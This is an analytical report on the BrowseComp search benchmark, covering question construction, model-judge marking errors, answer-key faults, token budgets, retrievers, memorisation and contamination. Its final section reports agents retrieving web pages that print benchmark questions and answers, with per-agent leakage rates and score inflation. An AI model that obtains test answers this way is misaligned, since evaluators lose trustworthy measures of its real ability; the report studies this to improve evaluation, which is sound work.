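# What BrowseComp measures, and how far its scores can be trusted as a sign of AI capability

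## What does BrowseComp ask, and how are answers marked?

BrowseComp, short for "Browsing Competition", is a set of 1,266 questions that OpenAI released in April 2025 to test whether AI systems can find obscure facts on the web. Each question has a short answer, such as a name or a title, and a system's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Developers and academic groups now report this score as a measure of how well their systems search.

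Most systems that take the test are search agents. A search agent is a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce more of it) that searches the web, reads pages and chooses its own next step until it answers. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe this cycle in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*. At each step, the model writes some reasoning and then searches, opens a document in full, or gives its final answer, which ends the run. A search returns a few results with short extracts. Whatever a search or document returns is added to the history that the model reads before its next step. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies these tools and sets limits. Liu and colleagues stopped every run at 128 turns or 150 minutes.

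### Building a question backwards

OpenAI wanted a harder test because models with fast browsing tools had mastered SimpleQA, an earlier set of simple factual questions, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Launches BrowseComp to Benchmark AI Agents' Web Search and Deep Research*. To write the BrowseComp questions, human trainers started with a fact, collected several of its characteristics that many other things share, and combined them into a question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check.

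Suppose a trainer bases a question on an invented doctoral thesis, *Frazil Ice in the Harbours of Lower Varn*. Asking who wrote it would be too easy, because one search on the title would give the answer, so the trainer asks for the title and gives five clues. The author defended the thesis in 1983 or 1984, at a university in a port town. The supervisor had once worked for a mining company, the acknowledgements thank a twin, and the author later sat on a town council. Someone who had the thesis could confirm all this fairly quickly, but someone who had only the question would have to search a catalogue of, say, 3 million theses. If each clue is true of one thesis in 20, any single clue still leaves 150,000 candidates. The searcher has to guess which clue a search engine can handle, use it to find candidates, and test them against the other clues.

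The trainers also checked that each question was difficult. They confirmed that GPT-4o (with and without browsing), the reasoning model o1 and an early version of OpenAI's search agent, Deep Research, all failed it. They ran five Google searches and made sure that the answer was not on the first page of results for any of them. They aimed for problems that would take most people more than ten minutes to solve.

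The table shows OpenAI's launch scores alongside partial reruns from the *BrowseComp* entry in Inspect Evals, a UK government library of AI evaluations.

| System | Web access | OpenAI's score | Rerun by Inspect Evals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | no | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | yes | 1.9% | 2.5% (first 276 questions) |
| o1 | no | 9.9% | 10% (first 100 questions) |
| Deep Research | yes | 51.5% | none |

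The low scores of GPT-4o and o1 are partly an effect of the selection, since trainers kept questions that those very models had failed. The Deep Research figure has the opposite problem. OpenAI had trained that agent on tasks of this kind, and Lee (2025), in *BrowseComp*, a set of reading notes on the launch paper, therefore treats 51.5% as closer to an upper bound than to a fair point of comparison. (Larger computing budgets raise the number further.)

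People found the questions hard too. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI's new browsing benchmark* reports that trainers attempted 1,255 questions they had not written and solved 29.2% of them within two hours. "Solved" here means only that the trainer arrived at an answer. Lee reports that trainers solved 367 questions, and that 317 of their answers matched OpenAI's. If we count only matching answers, as is done for agents, the human score is 317 out of 1,255, or about 25%.

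OpenAI presented BrowseComp as a partial measure of search ability and compared it to programming competitions, which it called an "incomplete but useful" benchmark for coding agents. The comparison is fair. Contest problems are small and self-contained, and a machine can check the solutions. Doing well at them takes real skill, but it is weak evidence of being able to maintain a large program for years or work out what a client wants. On OpenAI's account, BrowseComp likewise isolates one core ability, persistence and creativity in finding information, and leaves out much of what real users ask for. OpenAI still assumes that the test measures that ability accurately, which requires that each question has one right answer and that answers are marked correctly.

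### Can an author know that the answer is unique?

If a question identifies a thesis by five independent clues, each true of one thesis in 20, all five will hold together for about one thesis in 3.2 million (20⁵). Among 3 million theses, the expected number of chance matches besides the intended answer is about 0.94, so the probability of at least one is about 61% (1 − e^(−0.94)). Adding another such clue, for example that the thesis author's first degree was in music, lowers the expected number to 0.047 and the probability to about 5%. At that rate, nearly 60 of 1,266 questions built to the same standard would still have a second correct answer.

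Treating the clues as independent is a simplification that often makes the risk of a rival answer look lower than it is. A thesis about harbour ice is more likely than most to come from a university in a port town, so after a clue about the subject, a clue about the town would remove fewer candidates than the arithmetic suggests. If the sixth clue followed entirely from the other five, the risk would be back at 61%. Clues can also occur together less often than chance would predict, which leaves fewer rivals than expected. The author usually doesn't know how common each clue is or how large the pool is, only that the intended answer fits and that no rival has turned up so far.

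OpenAI's trainers dealt with this by writing about topics they knew well and by layering criteria. Later projects have made the check more explicit. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026), which generates questions of this type to train agents, requires that each core clue pick out a large set of candidates Cᵢ and that the intersection of all the sets be {t}, the target alone. A verifying agent looks for a similar item that also satisfies the question, and if it finds one, the question goes back for repair. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a similar test built on recent facts, has several language models propose candidate answers, and people then check whether any of them fits as well as the reference answer.

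All of these checks look for a counterexample, and failing to find one proves little. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) moved BrowseComp questions onto a frozen collection of 553 million documents. They state that guaranteeing no other answer fits a question would mean checking every document, which is infeasible even in that collection, let alone on the live web.

### From answer to mark

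The agent hands in an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence figure between 0% and 100%. A second language model, the model judge, then receives the question, the agent's response and the reference answer, which is the answer that the question's author recorded as correct. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, a version of the test with a fixed set of documents in place of the live web, print the instructions that their judge follows:

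1. Extract the final answer from the response, or write "None" if there isn't one.
2. Explain whether any meaningful difference separates it from the reference answer, without trying to solve the problem or arguing for another answer.
3. Write "yes" if the two match, allowing a small margin for numbers, and "no" otherwise.
4. Copy out the confidence figure, or put 100 if the agent gave none.

The score is the share of answers that the judge marks "yes". An answer that leaves a "the" out of the thesis title should still be marked correct. But if an agent finds a different thesis that fits every clue, it gets no credit, because the judge is instructed not to question the reference answer. The agent's explanation isn't marked, so a lucky guess gets full credit.

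The confidence figures are used to calculate the calibration error, which is meant to measure how far an agent's stated confidence departs from its actual accuracy. This statistic is less reliable than the accuracy score. Inspect Evals notes that OpenAI did not give its formula. Inspect Evals instead used a common one, which sorts answers into bands by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, weighted by band size. The reruns reproduced OpenAI's accuracy figures to within a point but missed its calibration error for o1 by 17 points. Lee was rightly puzzled by the launch figure of 91% for Deep Research. Under the common formula, an agent that stated 100% confidence in every answer and was right 51.5% of the time would have a calibration error of 48.5%, so either OpenAI calculated something else or Deep Research was most confident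 where it was wrong.

Different groups also use different models to mark the answers. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4.1, and Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o. By default, the Inspect Evals version uses the model being tested to mark its own answers.

### How often is the mark wrong?

Judges make two kinds of mistake, and they push the score in opposite directions. Let a be the true accuracy, r the rate at which the judge rejects right answers and w the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. Then

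observed score = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)w

*VisualNeedle* (2026), a short-answer test about details in crowded images, reports an audit of its automatic marking. Human reviewers checked 1,800 verdicts and judged 793 of the answers correct, or 44.1%. The automatic procedure had rejected 3 of those 793 (r = 0.4%) and accepted 61 of the 1,007 wrong answers (w = 6.1%). The formula gives 0.441 × 0.996 + 0.559 × 0.061, or 47.3%, about three points too high. With the same error rates, a system that is right 10% of the time would score 15.4%, and one that is right 90% of the time would score 90.3%. Lenient marking mainly inflates the scores of weak systems, because they give more wrong answers that could be accepted.

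No public audit appears to give r and w for the judge on BrowseComp's own 1,266 questions. The nearest evidence is in *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested agents on BrowseComp-Plus and three other search benchmarks. A manual review of 200 randomly chosen examples disagreed with the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, once. That is reassuring, but one error in 200 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 3%, and the paper does not say whether the judge wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected the answer. Older and smaller judges do worse. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) manually checked 100 verdicts by the open model Gemma-2-27b on HotPotQA, whose short-answer questions require combining several facts, and found 4% false positives and 1% false negatives. On mathematics answers, the same model had a false positive rate of 15%, while GPT-4o had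 a false negative rate of 10%, and all of those errors were about units. The choice of judge can therefore matter, at least where the format of an answer is open to dispute.

This kind of check assumes that the reference answer is correct, but it can be wrong. Before release, OpenAI cut the set from 1,287 questions to 1,266 because of ambiguous or incorrect answers. There may be more, since 50 of the 367 answers that trainers reached in the human trial disagreed with the reference. The published counts don't show how many of those 50 were the trainer's mistake. OpenAI also looked at the questions that Deep Research never solved in 64 attempts. Weights & Biases reports that the agent could find supporting evidence for most of them when given the answer. This is limited evidence that the reference answers are correct, because an agent looking for support for a given answer is unlikely to come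 across another answer that fits.

Outside groups have since confirmed errors. While building their version, Chen and colleagues removed 13 questions that were ambiguous or had several valid answers. They also found questions with false premises, including one whose clues merged two people with the same name. Their annotators passed 830 of the 1,005 questions they examined. Most of the rest failed because nobody could assemble the evidence in reasonable time, so their answers may still be correct.

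Zhao and colleagues then sampled 200 of the surviving questions, split each into its separate clues and had a model check candidate answers against each clue. After human review, they confirmed 10 faulty items, or 5%, and published corrections. Since people reviewed only what the model had flagged, 5% is better read as a minimum for that sample. The faults affect scores differently. An agent may still find the intended answer despite a false clue and be marked correct, but when a question has a second valid answer, an agent that gives it is marked wrong, which raises r in the formula. Still, finding 10 faulty items compared with one disputed verdict suggests that the answer key is a bigger source of error than the judge.

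Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues also found inaccurate clues, and kept 37 of their 80 BrowseComp questions unchanged. Many of their edits to the other 43 fitted a question to what their document collection could support, so 43 is not a count of errors. All these corrections are in derived datasets, and anyone who runs the original file still marks answers against the original key.

In the format's defence, every alternative is harder to mark than a BrowseComp answer, which has only one item to check. *VADE* (2026) tested a model judge on 60 long answers to finance and law tasks, each graded against a list of required items. The judge and human reviewers agreed on 96.7% of individual items but only 81.7% of whole answers. An answer passed only if every item passed, so with more than ten items per answer, small disagreements added up.

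## Does the test reward research skill or persistence?

BrowseComp grades only the short answer, so much of what people mean by research has no effect on the score. A historian interested in the invented thesis on harbour ice would probably want to know which other theses covered the subject, whether their freeze-up dates agree, and which records to trust where they conflict. Her first request might be vague, in which case a good assistant would ask what she meant. An agent that names the right thesis gets full credit without doing any of this, and doing all of it earns no credit if the final answer is wrong.

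Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) make a version of this criticism in *DeepSearchQA*, which presents a test of complete answer lists that they built at Google. They argue that single-answer tests, including BrowseComp, encourage agents to hunt for one item when many real requests call for exhaustive coverage. To compile a full list, an agent has to combine entries from incomplete sources, recognise when two differently worded entries are the same thing, and decide when to stop. Stopping is much easier on BrowseComp, because a candidate that fits every clue signals that the search is over. Someone listing theses on harbour ice gets no such signal, since failing to find an eleventh doesn't show that there are only ten.

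The same signal makes persistence useful. If an agent has a 20% chance of finding the thesis in one attempt, and recognises it when it does, ten independent attempts give it an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰), even though its searching hasn't improved. Attempts by one model tend to fail in similar ways, so the real gain is smaller, but a system with enough attempts could still outscore one that searches better.

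OpenAI's decision to count persistence as a skill is reasonable, because an assistant that gives up after three searches is not much use for finding obscure facts. But persistence alone doesn't get an agent very far. If each of the 3 million thesis records takes 500 tokens to read (a token is a word or part of a word), reading them all would take 1.5 billion tokens. Searching on one clue leaves 150,000 records, or 75 million tokens. Combining two clues leaves 7,500 records and 3.75 million tokens, and combining three leaves 375 records and fewer than 200,000 tokens. An agent with a budget of 1 million tokens would have to search on three clues at once, while an agent with 10 million could get by with two. A larger budget makes up for some lack of skill, but an agent that can't combine clues would fail even with 10 million tokens.

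### What does a larger budget buy?

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) and its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) report BrowseComp scores for the models working alone and in groups.

| Model and arrangement | Token budget per question | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 10 million | 83.73% |
| Opus 4.6, coordinator with subagents | 1 million for the coordinator; each subagent can hold 200,000 at once | 86.57% |
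| Mythos 5, one agent | 10 million | 88.0% |
| Mythos 5, team of ten | 1 million per agent | about 92.2% |
| Mythos 5, lead agent with subagents | 1 million per agent, any number of subagents | 93.3% |

Going from one agent to the best group of agents raised Mythos 5's score by 5.3 points, or about 67 questions, and removed 44% of its errors. Opus 4.6 gained 2.8 points from a coordinator that did no searching and only handed out work. That gain is two-thirds of the 4.3-point gap between the two models as single agents. Anyone who compared a group of Opus 4.6 agents with a single Mythos 5 agent would therefore miss most of the difference between the models.

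These comparisons don't hold token use constant. The ten agents had a limit of 1 million tokens each, which adds up to the single agent's limit of 10 million, but Anthropic reports that token use rose with the number of agents. The best arrangement had no overall limit. So we can't tell how much of the gain came from dividing up the work and how much from using more tokens. On questions that earlier Claude models had usually failed, the team of ten was typically 1.6 times as fast as one agent, but on easier questions it was slightly slower.

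A higher token limit can also raise a single agent's score, but only if the model can make use of the extra tokens. Opus 4.6 scored higher as Anthropic raised its limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens, although it didn't reach the limit on most questions. It was able to work this long through compaction, in which the model replaces older parts of its history with a summary. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 didn't improve with a larger limit. When Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 used the same number of tokens on average, Opus 4.6 was 20 points more accurate.

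The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has found the same pattern on other tasks. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of up to 12 models with large token budgets on seven benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine, cybersecurity and expert knowledge. On the five main benchmarks, the budgets were ten to a thousand times the usual ones. The models could also submit answers repeatedly. In some runs they were told whether each answer was correct, and in others only that it had been saved. Larger budgets helped substantially on several benchmarks, and newer models usually reached higher scores at the large budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens on its cybersecurity tasks increased the length of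 task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours to 14. Task length here means the time a skilled person would need.

BrowseComp was not among the seven benchmarks, but AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where agents can check their own work and recover from mistakes, and BrowseComp's answers are designed to be easy to check. By contrast, every model stopped improving within the usual budget on HealthBench, where models answer medical questions and a judge grades the replies against doctors' criteria. AISI recommends that evaluators report a curve of performance against computing effort, and treat a score as a lower bound if the curve is still rising when the test ends. Two developers' headline BrowseComp scores are therefore hard to compare unless their budgets match. Anthropic plots Mythos 5's score against average cost at several budgets, which is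 more informative than the single figure of 88.0%.

### Do better agents search for longer?

Liu and colleagues ran six agents with the same search tool on BrowseComp-Plus, the version of the test with a fixed corpus, and found that the agents that searched most did not score highest. This suggests that persistence is not the main reason some agents do better than others. GLM 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 74.1%, with a median of 14 searches per question, while gpt-oss-120b had the lowest, 38.0%, with 33. Accuracy had almost no relation to how much text an agent accumulated (r = 0.16), but it closely followed the share of relevant documents the agent had found by its 25th search (r = 0.99). Six agents are too few for either correlation to be precise, but the difference between the two is large.

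Liu and colleagues divided each run into episodes, each made up of one search and any documents the agent opened before the next search. Depending on the agent, between 77.5% and 93.6% of episodes turned up no new relevant document. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as runs that ended in a right one. An agent stops once it has found the answer and keeps searching if it hasn't, so failure leads to long searches at least as much as long searches lead to failure.

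Agents limited to 20 episodes would each keep an estimated 86% to 92% of their correct answers, and those limited to 40 would keep 97% or more. The estimate assumes that an agent forced to stop after finding the answer would still give it, so a real limit might eliminate more correct answers. By this estimate, persistence past the twentieth episode accounts for roughly 8% to 14% of correct answers. That is a small part of the difference between a weak agent and a strong one, but it is enough to change the ranking of systems that are only a few points apart.

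The result held up on the live web, where four of the agents attempted 200 of the original BrowseComp questions. GLM 5.1 again did best, answering 64.0% correctly with about 65 searches and page visits per question. Deepseek V4 Pro used 81 per question and answered 61.5% correctly.

This is compatible with Anthropic's results, because Anthropic varied the budget of a single model and Liu and colleagues compared different models. Chen and colleagues varied effort within one model on BrowseComp-Plus. They ran gpt-oss-120b at three settings that control how much it reasons:

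- At low effort, it made 2.2 searches per question and scored 24.9%.
- At medium effort, it made 9.6 searches and scored 37.6%.
- At high effort, it made 18.4 searches and scored 42.9%.

Raising the effort from low to medium added about 1.7 points per extra search, and raising it from medium to high added about 0.6. The model also reasoned more at each higher setting, so the extra searches don't account for all of the gain. A smaller model in the same family, gpt-oss-20b, scored 34.6% at high effort, well above the larger model's score at low effort. More effort can therefore reverse the order of two models, despite diminishing returns.

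### How much does the search engine contribute?

An agent's score also depends on its search engine, which the model's developer may not control. This effect is hard to measure on the live web because search companies don't disclose how they rank pages and can change their methods at any time. To address this, Chen and colleagues created BrowseComp-Plus, in which agents search a fixed corpus of 100,195 documents instead of the live web. For each of the 830 questions, the corpus includes an average of about six documents that contain the evidence for the answer. To make these hard to find, the researchers had a model split each question into simpler ones, ran those through Google, and added the resulting pages as distractors.

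The researchers could then keep the agent and the documents the same and change only the retriever, the program that picks out documents in response to a query. The retrievers included BM25, a long-established method that matches words, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural network that represents texts as lists of numbers and compares them by meaning. With BM25, GPT-5 answered 55.9% of questions correctly, made 23.2 searches per question, and cost $400 for the whole run. With the neural retriever, it answered 70.1% correctly, made 21.7 searches per question, and cost $361. The same change raised Claude Opus 4's score from 15.5% to 36.1%.

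The effect is easiest to see in the results for one model, GPT-4.1.

| What GPT-4.1 had to work with | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 14.6% | 10.4 |
| Neural retriever | 35.4% | 8.7 |
| Neural retriever, plus a tool for reading whole documents | 43.6% | 10.0 |
| Neural retriever, plus a second model that reorders the results | 47.1% | 8.8 |
| All the evidence documents, supplied directly | 93.5% | none |

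The retriever can also change which model scores higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 19.0% with BM25, ahead of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, but 28.7% with the neural retriever, behind all three. A BrowseComp score on the live web therefore reflects both the model and its search engine, so comparing two developers' systems may partly mean comparing their search engines.

The last row of the table shows that GPT-4.1, which is not a reasoning model, answered nearly every question once it had the right documents. Human reviewers confirmed that the remaining questions could also be answered from those documents. BrowseComp requires an agent to combine clues, but the hard part is using them to decide where to look. Drawing a conclusion from the sources, which is often the difficult part of research, is comparatively easy.

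It is less certain how far these results apply to the web, which is far larger than a collection of 100,000 documents. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* that such a small collection removes the main difficulty, ranking the right page above millions of plausible rivals. They built BrowseComp-Wikipedia, with 232 questions derived from BrowseComp and a corpus of 25.6 million English Wikipedia documents, about 255 times as many as in BrowseComp-Plus.

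Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection and tested two agents on a corpus enlarged to 9.8 million documents. They concluded that the ranking of agents and retrievers did not change. However, the size of the differences did change. On the original corpus, the agent built on Qwen3-32B scored 10.4% with the neural retriever and 3.5% with BM25, about three times as high. On the larger corpus it scored 7.1% and 5.4%, about 1.3 times as high. Both agents were weak, so the test doesn't show what would happen to GPT-5, but GPT-5's 14-point gain from the better retriever may well be smaller in a web-sized collection.

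Yang and colleagues also challenge the value of persistence. Their system makes a single search, which it prepares in three steps:

1. A language model suggests words that a relevant document would probably contain but that the question doesn't.
2. The system checks how many documents in the corpus contain each word, and discards words that are absent or too common.
3. It runs one BM25 search that combines the original question with the surviving words.

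The second step matters because BM25 gives rare words more weight. A word's weight is log(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), where N is the number of documents in the corpus and n is the number that contain the word. In a corpus of 25.6 million documents, a word like "frazil" that appeared in 100 would have a weight of about 12.4, and a word like "university" that appeared in 5 million would have a weight of about 1.6. An agent that knows these counts can choose words that single out the documents it wants.

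On BrowseComp-Wikipedia, this single search found more of the relevant documents than agents that used Perplexity's search service for up to 100 turns. But it placed only 15.3% of the relevant documents in its top 10 results and 36.1% in its top 100, so it would often leave an agent without the evidence it needed. These figures measure how many relevant documents were found, rather than how many questions were answered correctly, and Yang and colleagues designed both the system and the test. Their result is better evidence that current agents write poor queries than that persistence is unnecessary.

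### What happens when agents have to do more?

If single answers conceal a weakness in thoroughness, agents that do well on BrowseComp might do badly when they have to find everything. The test that Gupta and colleagues built, DeepSearchQA, has 900 prompts in 17 fields. Most of its difficulty comes from prompts whose answer is a complete set, though some have a single answer. The main measure is F1, which combines precision P (the share of submitted items that are correct) and recall R (the share of correct items that the agent submitted):

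F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose there are ten theses on harbour ice and an agent lists eight, of which six are correct. Its precision is 75%, its recall is 60% and its F1 is 67%. If it listed 40 theses and included all ten, its recall would be 100%, but its precision would be 25% and its F1 would fall to 40%. Gupta and colleagues also count the answers that include every correct item and nothing else.

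The strongest BrowseComp systems do well here too. Opus 4.6 had an F1 of 91.3% with one agent and 92.5% with several. Mythos 5 reached 94.2%, with 87.0% of its answers fully correct, under a limit of only 1 million tokens. At least for these models, skill at finding one obscure item seems to go with skill at compiling a complete list. That weakens the criticism that BrowseComp doesn't measure thoroughness, although results from one developer's models can't show whether the two tests would rank all models in the same order.

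DeepSearchQA doesn't address other parts of the criticism. Its prompts specify a date or a fixed data source to keep the answers from changing, so an agent seldom has to work out what the user wants or which source to believe. Gupta and colleagues grade only the final list, so an agent can get full credit for a correct list with no explanation.

DRACO, a 2026 benchmark from the search company Perplexity, comes closer to ordinary research. The agent has to write a report for each of 100 tasks, which are derived from users' requests in fields from finance to medicine. A model grades each report against criteria that experts wrote for that task, covering factual accuracy, breadth and depth, presentation, and citations. Mythos 5 scored 86.4%. Anthropic limited the model to 1 million tokens and left out compaction because it "does not significantly help for this task", whereas on BrowseComp a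 budget of 10 million tokens had been worthwhile. This is some evidence that persistence matters less when the agent has to write a report.

DRACO's broader score is also less stable. The DRACO paper reports that changing the judge could move scores by 10 to 25 points, although the systems' ranking stayed the same. Anthropic had to replace the original judge, so its score of 86.4% is not comparable with the scores that Perplexity published. BrowseComp avoids most of this problem because it asks only for a short answer.

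Results on professional work are lower. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, tested Claude Fable 5 on financial research that includes reading companies' regulatory filings. Fable 5, which is the same model as Mythos 5 with added safeguards, scored 56.3%, behind Gemini 3.5 Flash. The two results show that a model can be very good at finding obscure facts and still fail many research tasks in a specialised field. The gap between 56.3% and the 88.0% on BrowseComp doesn't show how much BrowseComp overstates research ability, because the two tests measure different things.

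The clearest evidence that rankings can differ comes from BrowseComp-Plus, in which Chen and colleagues asked agents to cite their sources and measured what share of the known evidence documents each agent cited. With the neural retriever, gpt-oss-120b had an accuracy of 42.9% and Claude Opus 4 had 36.1%, and the two found similar shares of the evidence. But Opus 4 cited 36.7% of the evidence documents, while gpt-oss-120b cited only 29.3%. GPT-4.1 was within a point of Opus 4 on accuracy, though slightly lower, and cited just 22.4%. Someone who needed to check the answers would have good reason to choose Opus 4, even though it was less accurate than gpt-oss-120b.

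## Are agents searching, or recalling and looking up answers?

An agent can name the right thesis without finding it in the way BrowseComp intends. This can happen in three ways:

- The model may know the subject. If its training data included a library catalogue that listed *Frazil Ice in the Harbours of Lower Varn*, it might guess the title from the clues.
- The model may have seen the question and its answer in training, because someone had posted them online. This is training contamination.
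- The agent's own search may return a page that prints the question or the answer. This is search-time contamination.

Broad knowledge and having seen the test question before can both raise a score that people read as a measure of searching. Only broad knowledge is also useful outside the test, where someone who wants the title may not mind whether the agent remembered it or found it, as long as the agent checked.

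### How much can models answer from memory?

The simplest check is to take away the search tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (May 2026) tested six models on the BrowseComp questions closed-book, with no tools, and gave each model four tries per question. The share of questions a model solved in at least one of the four tries, called pass@4, ranged from 20.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro to 44.5% for MiniMax M2.5. With search tools, the two models scored 69.8% and 73.0%. Search added 49.4 points to DeepSeek's score but only 28.5 to MiniMax's, a difference that an ordinary BrowseComp result doesn't show.

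Pass@4 counts a question as solved if any of four tries succeeds, so it is easier to score well on than the usual single try. MiniMax M2.5's pass@4 of 44.5% means its single-try accuracy is somewhere between 13.7% and 44.5%. The low end assumes it had the same chance on every question (1 − 0.863⁴ = 44.5%), and the high end assumes it always solved the same questions and never any others.

When Pang and colleagues asked for answers in a single turn without retrieval, GPT-5.5 got up to 28% of BrowseComp questions right. Open models built on the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B averaged 1.5%. When the test launched in 2025, o1 scored 9.9% without web access, so the share of questions a leading model can answer from memory seems to have grown considerably.

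Closed-book scores don't show where the answers came from. Pang and colleagues attribute GPT-5.5's result to broad knowledge, but a model that had seen leaked test items would also do well. MiniMax M2.5's score gives some reason to suspect leakage. Larger models usually know more facts, yet this model, with 230 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), scored 44.5% closed-book on BrowseComp-Plus, while Kimi-K2.6, with a trillion, scored 25.5%. The researchers used different reasoning settings for different models, though, which may explain some of the gap. New questions about old facts would be a better test, because broad knowledge should still help a model answer many of them, but memorised test items should not.

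### Do agents follow the evidence or their own guesses?

*LiveBrowseComp* argues that agents often guess an answer from memory and use search mainly to confirm it, which the paper calls intrinsic knowledge dependence. An agent that works this way could do well on BrowseComp but fail on a subject it knows nothing about.

They tested the idea on BrowseComp-Plus, whose fixed corpus let them control what the agents could find. They removed every document that supported the right answer and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. All six models did worse with this search tool than with no tool, and their average pass@4 was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% closed-book.

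This shows that after a fruitless search, a model can get questions wrong that it would otherwise have answered correctly, but there is more than one possible reason. The misleading documents may have fooled some agents. They would most affect an agent that trusts what it reads over what it remembers, which is nearly the opposite of depending on memory. The instructions may also have mattered, because the researchers told the closed-book models to make their best guess when uncertain but by default warned search agents against unsupported speculation. A search agent might well drop a correct guess that it couldn't support. Running both conditions with the same instructions and no misleading documents would help to separate these explanations.

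The researchers also traced where the key information in each query first appeared. For more than half of the queries, it came from the model's own reasoning rather than from a retrieved document, and the share rose above 60% late in the runs. That fits the guess-and-confirm account, but skilled searching can produce the same pattern. For example, the single-search system that Yang and colleagues built works by predicting words that the right document will contain.

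When a search returned supporting evidence, agents used it in only 24.7% to 32.2% of cases, depending on the model. Evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds, so these figures exclude evidence the agent used later. Even so, these low rates suggest that agents often overlook evidence they find.

### Do the scores hold up on recent facts?

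If memory raises BrowseComp scores, agents should do worse on facts too recent for them to have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* tests this with 335 questions. The researchers took events from six regularly updated sources, including databases of films, sports matches and earthquakes, and dropped those that had attracted wide attention. Annotators then wrote questions that each depended on at least one fact from the previous 90 days. Checkers searched for older pages and rejected any question that could be answered from those alone.

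Every model scored below 2% closed-book. With search tools, the 11 models scored between 51.4% and 77.3% on BrowseComp, but only 28.0% to 43.2% on the new test. (These figures are avg@4, the average accuracy over four tries.) Individual models' scores fell by 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average drop of 28.6.

Harder questions probably don't explain the agents' results on the new test, because people who attempted both sets solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones, and took similar amounts of time. Agents also settled a cluster of BrowseComp questions within a few turns, as they would if they were confirming guesses, and this cluster largely disappeared on the new test.

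This is good evidence that memory helps on BrowseComp, but weaker evidence that memory explains the whole fall. If memory explained all of it, models with higher closed-book scores should have fallen further. Among the six models with published closed-book scores on BrowseComp-Plus, the correlation between those scores and the size of the fall is only about 0.3. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% closed-book and fell 32.4 points, while GLM 5.1 scored 23.3% and fell 34.1 points.

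Other features of the test may have contributed. All the agents used one search service, which may cover new and obscure pages poorly, and the researchers' scaffold didn't use compaction. Pang and colleagues later ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the same test with a different scaffold and got 48.1%, up from the original 38.3%.

The researchers also conclude that BrowseComp rankings don't reliably carry over to recent facts. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two tests put the models in the same order. They report that BrowseComp's rank correlation is 0.87 with its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, but only 0.74 with LiveBrowseComp. With 11 models, a single one can make a large difference, and DeepSeek v3.2 came last on BrowseComp but sixth on LiveBrowseComp. Without it, the published scores give a rank correlation of about 0.92 with LiveBrowseComp and 0.86 with BrowseComp-ZH. So BrowseComp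 may still put most models in roughly the right order, though it probably overstates how well agents find things they don't already know.

### How often do agents find test material online?

Asking about recent facts is no protection against a web page that prints the answer. In June 2026, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, divided this problem into three grades:

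- **Benchmark metadata leakage:** the search results include a link that points to the test, for example because the address contains the test's name. The agent hasn't opened the page yet.
- **Question-context leakage:** the agent retrieves the wording of the question, or the passage on which someone based it, but not the answer.
- **Explicit answer leakage:** the agent retrieves both the question and its answer.

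They measured all three on six sets of medical and science questions, not on BrowseComp, and mostly with one agent, Tongyi DeepResearch. Only explicit answers helped consistently. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, the agent came across the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Its provisional answers were right 19% of the time just before it saw the answer and 79% just after. When it found the wording of a question without the answer, its final accuracy was 62%, well below its overall 87%.

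Their headline estimate is that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. The agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on questions for which its searches returned no link to test material. But it found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can have added at most two points to its score. Exposure to answers can also make very little difference to scores. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set, yet it scored 99% with search and 97% without.

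For BrowseComp itself, the best evidence comes from *Glasseek* (October 2026). Pang and colleagues searched the records of five agents for attempts to reach test material, and had a model check whether the retrieved content matched the question. They then compared accuracy with and without that material blocked.

| Agent | Runs with leakage | Accuracy in those runs, before and after blocking | Overall accuracy, before and after blocking |
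|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6%, 46.5% | 63.4%, 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1%, 62.2% | 68.6%, 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9%, 75.4% | 70.2%, 69.6% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0%, 76.2% | 64.2%, 64.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8%, 51.9% | 71.3%, 70.8% |

The effect on the overall score depends on how many runs leak and how much accuracy those runs lose after blocking. For Agents-A1, accuracy fell 45.1 points on the 11.2% of runs that leaked, which lowered its overall score by about 5 points. The agent still answered nearly half of the affected questions correctly after blocking, so treating every leaked run as a false success would overstate the problem.

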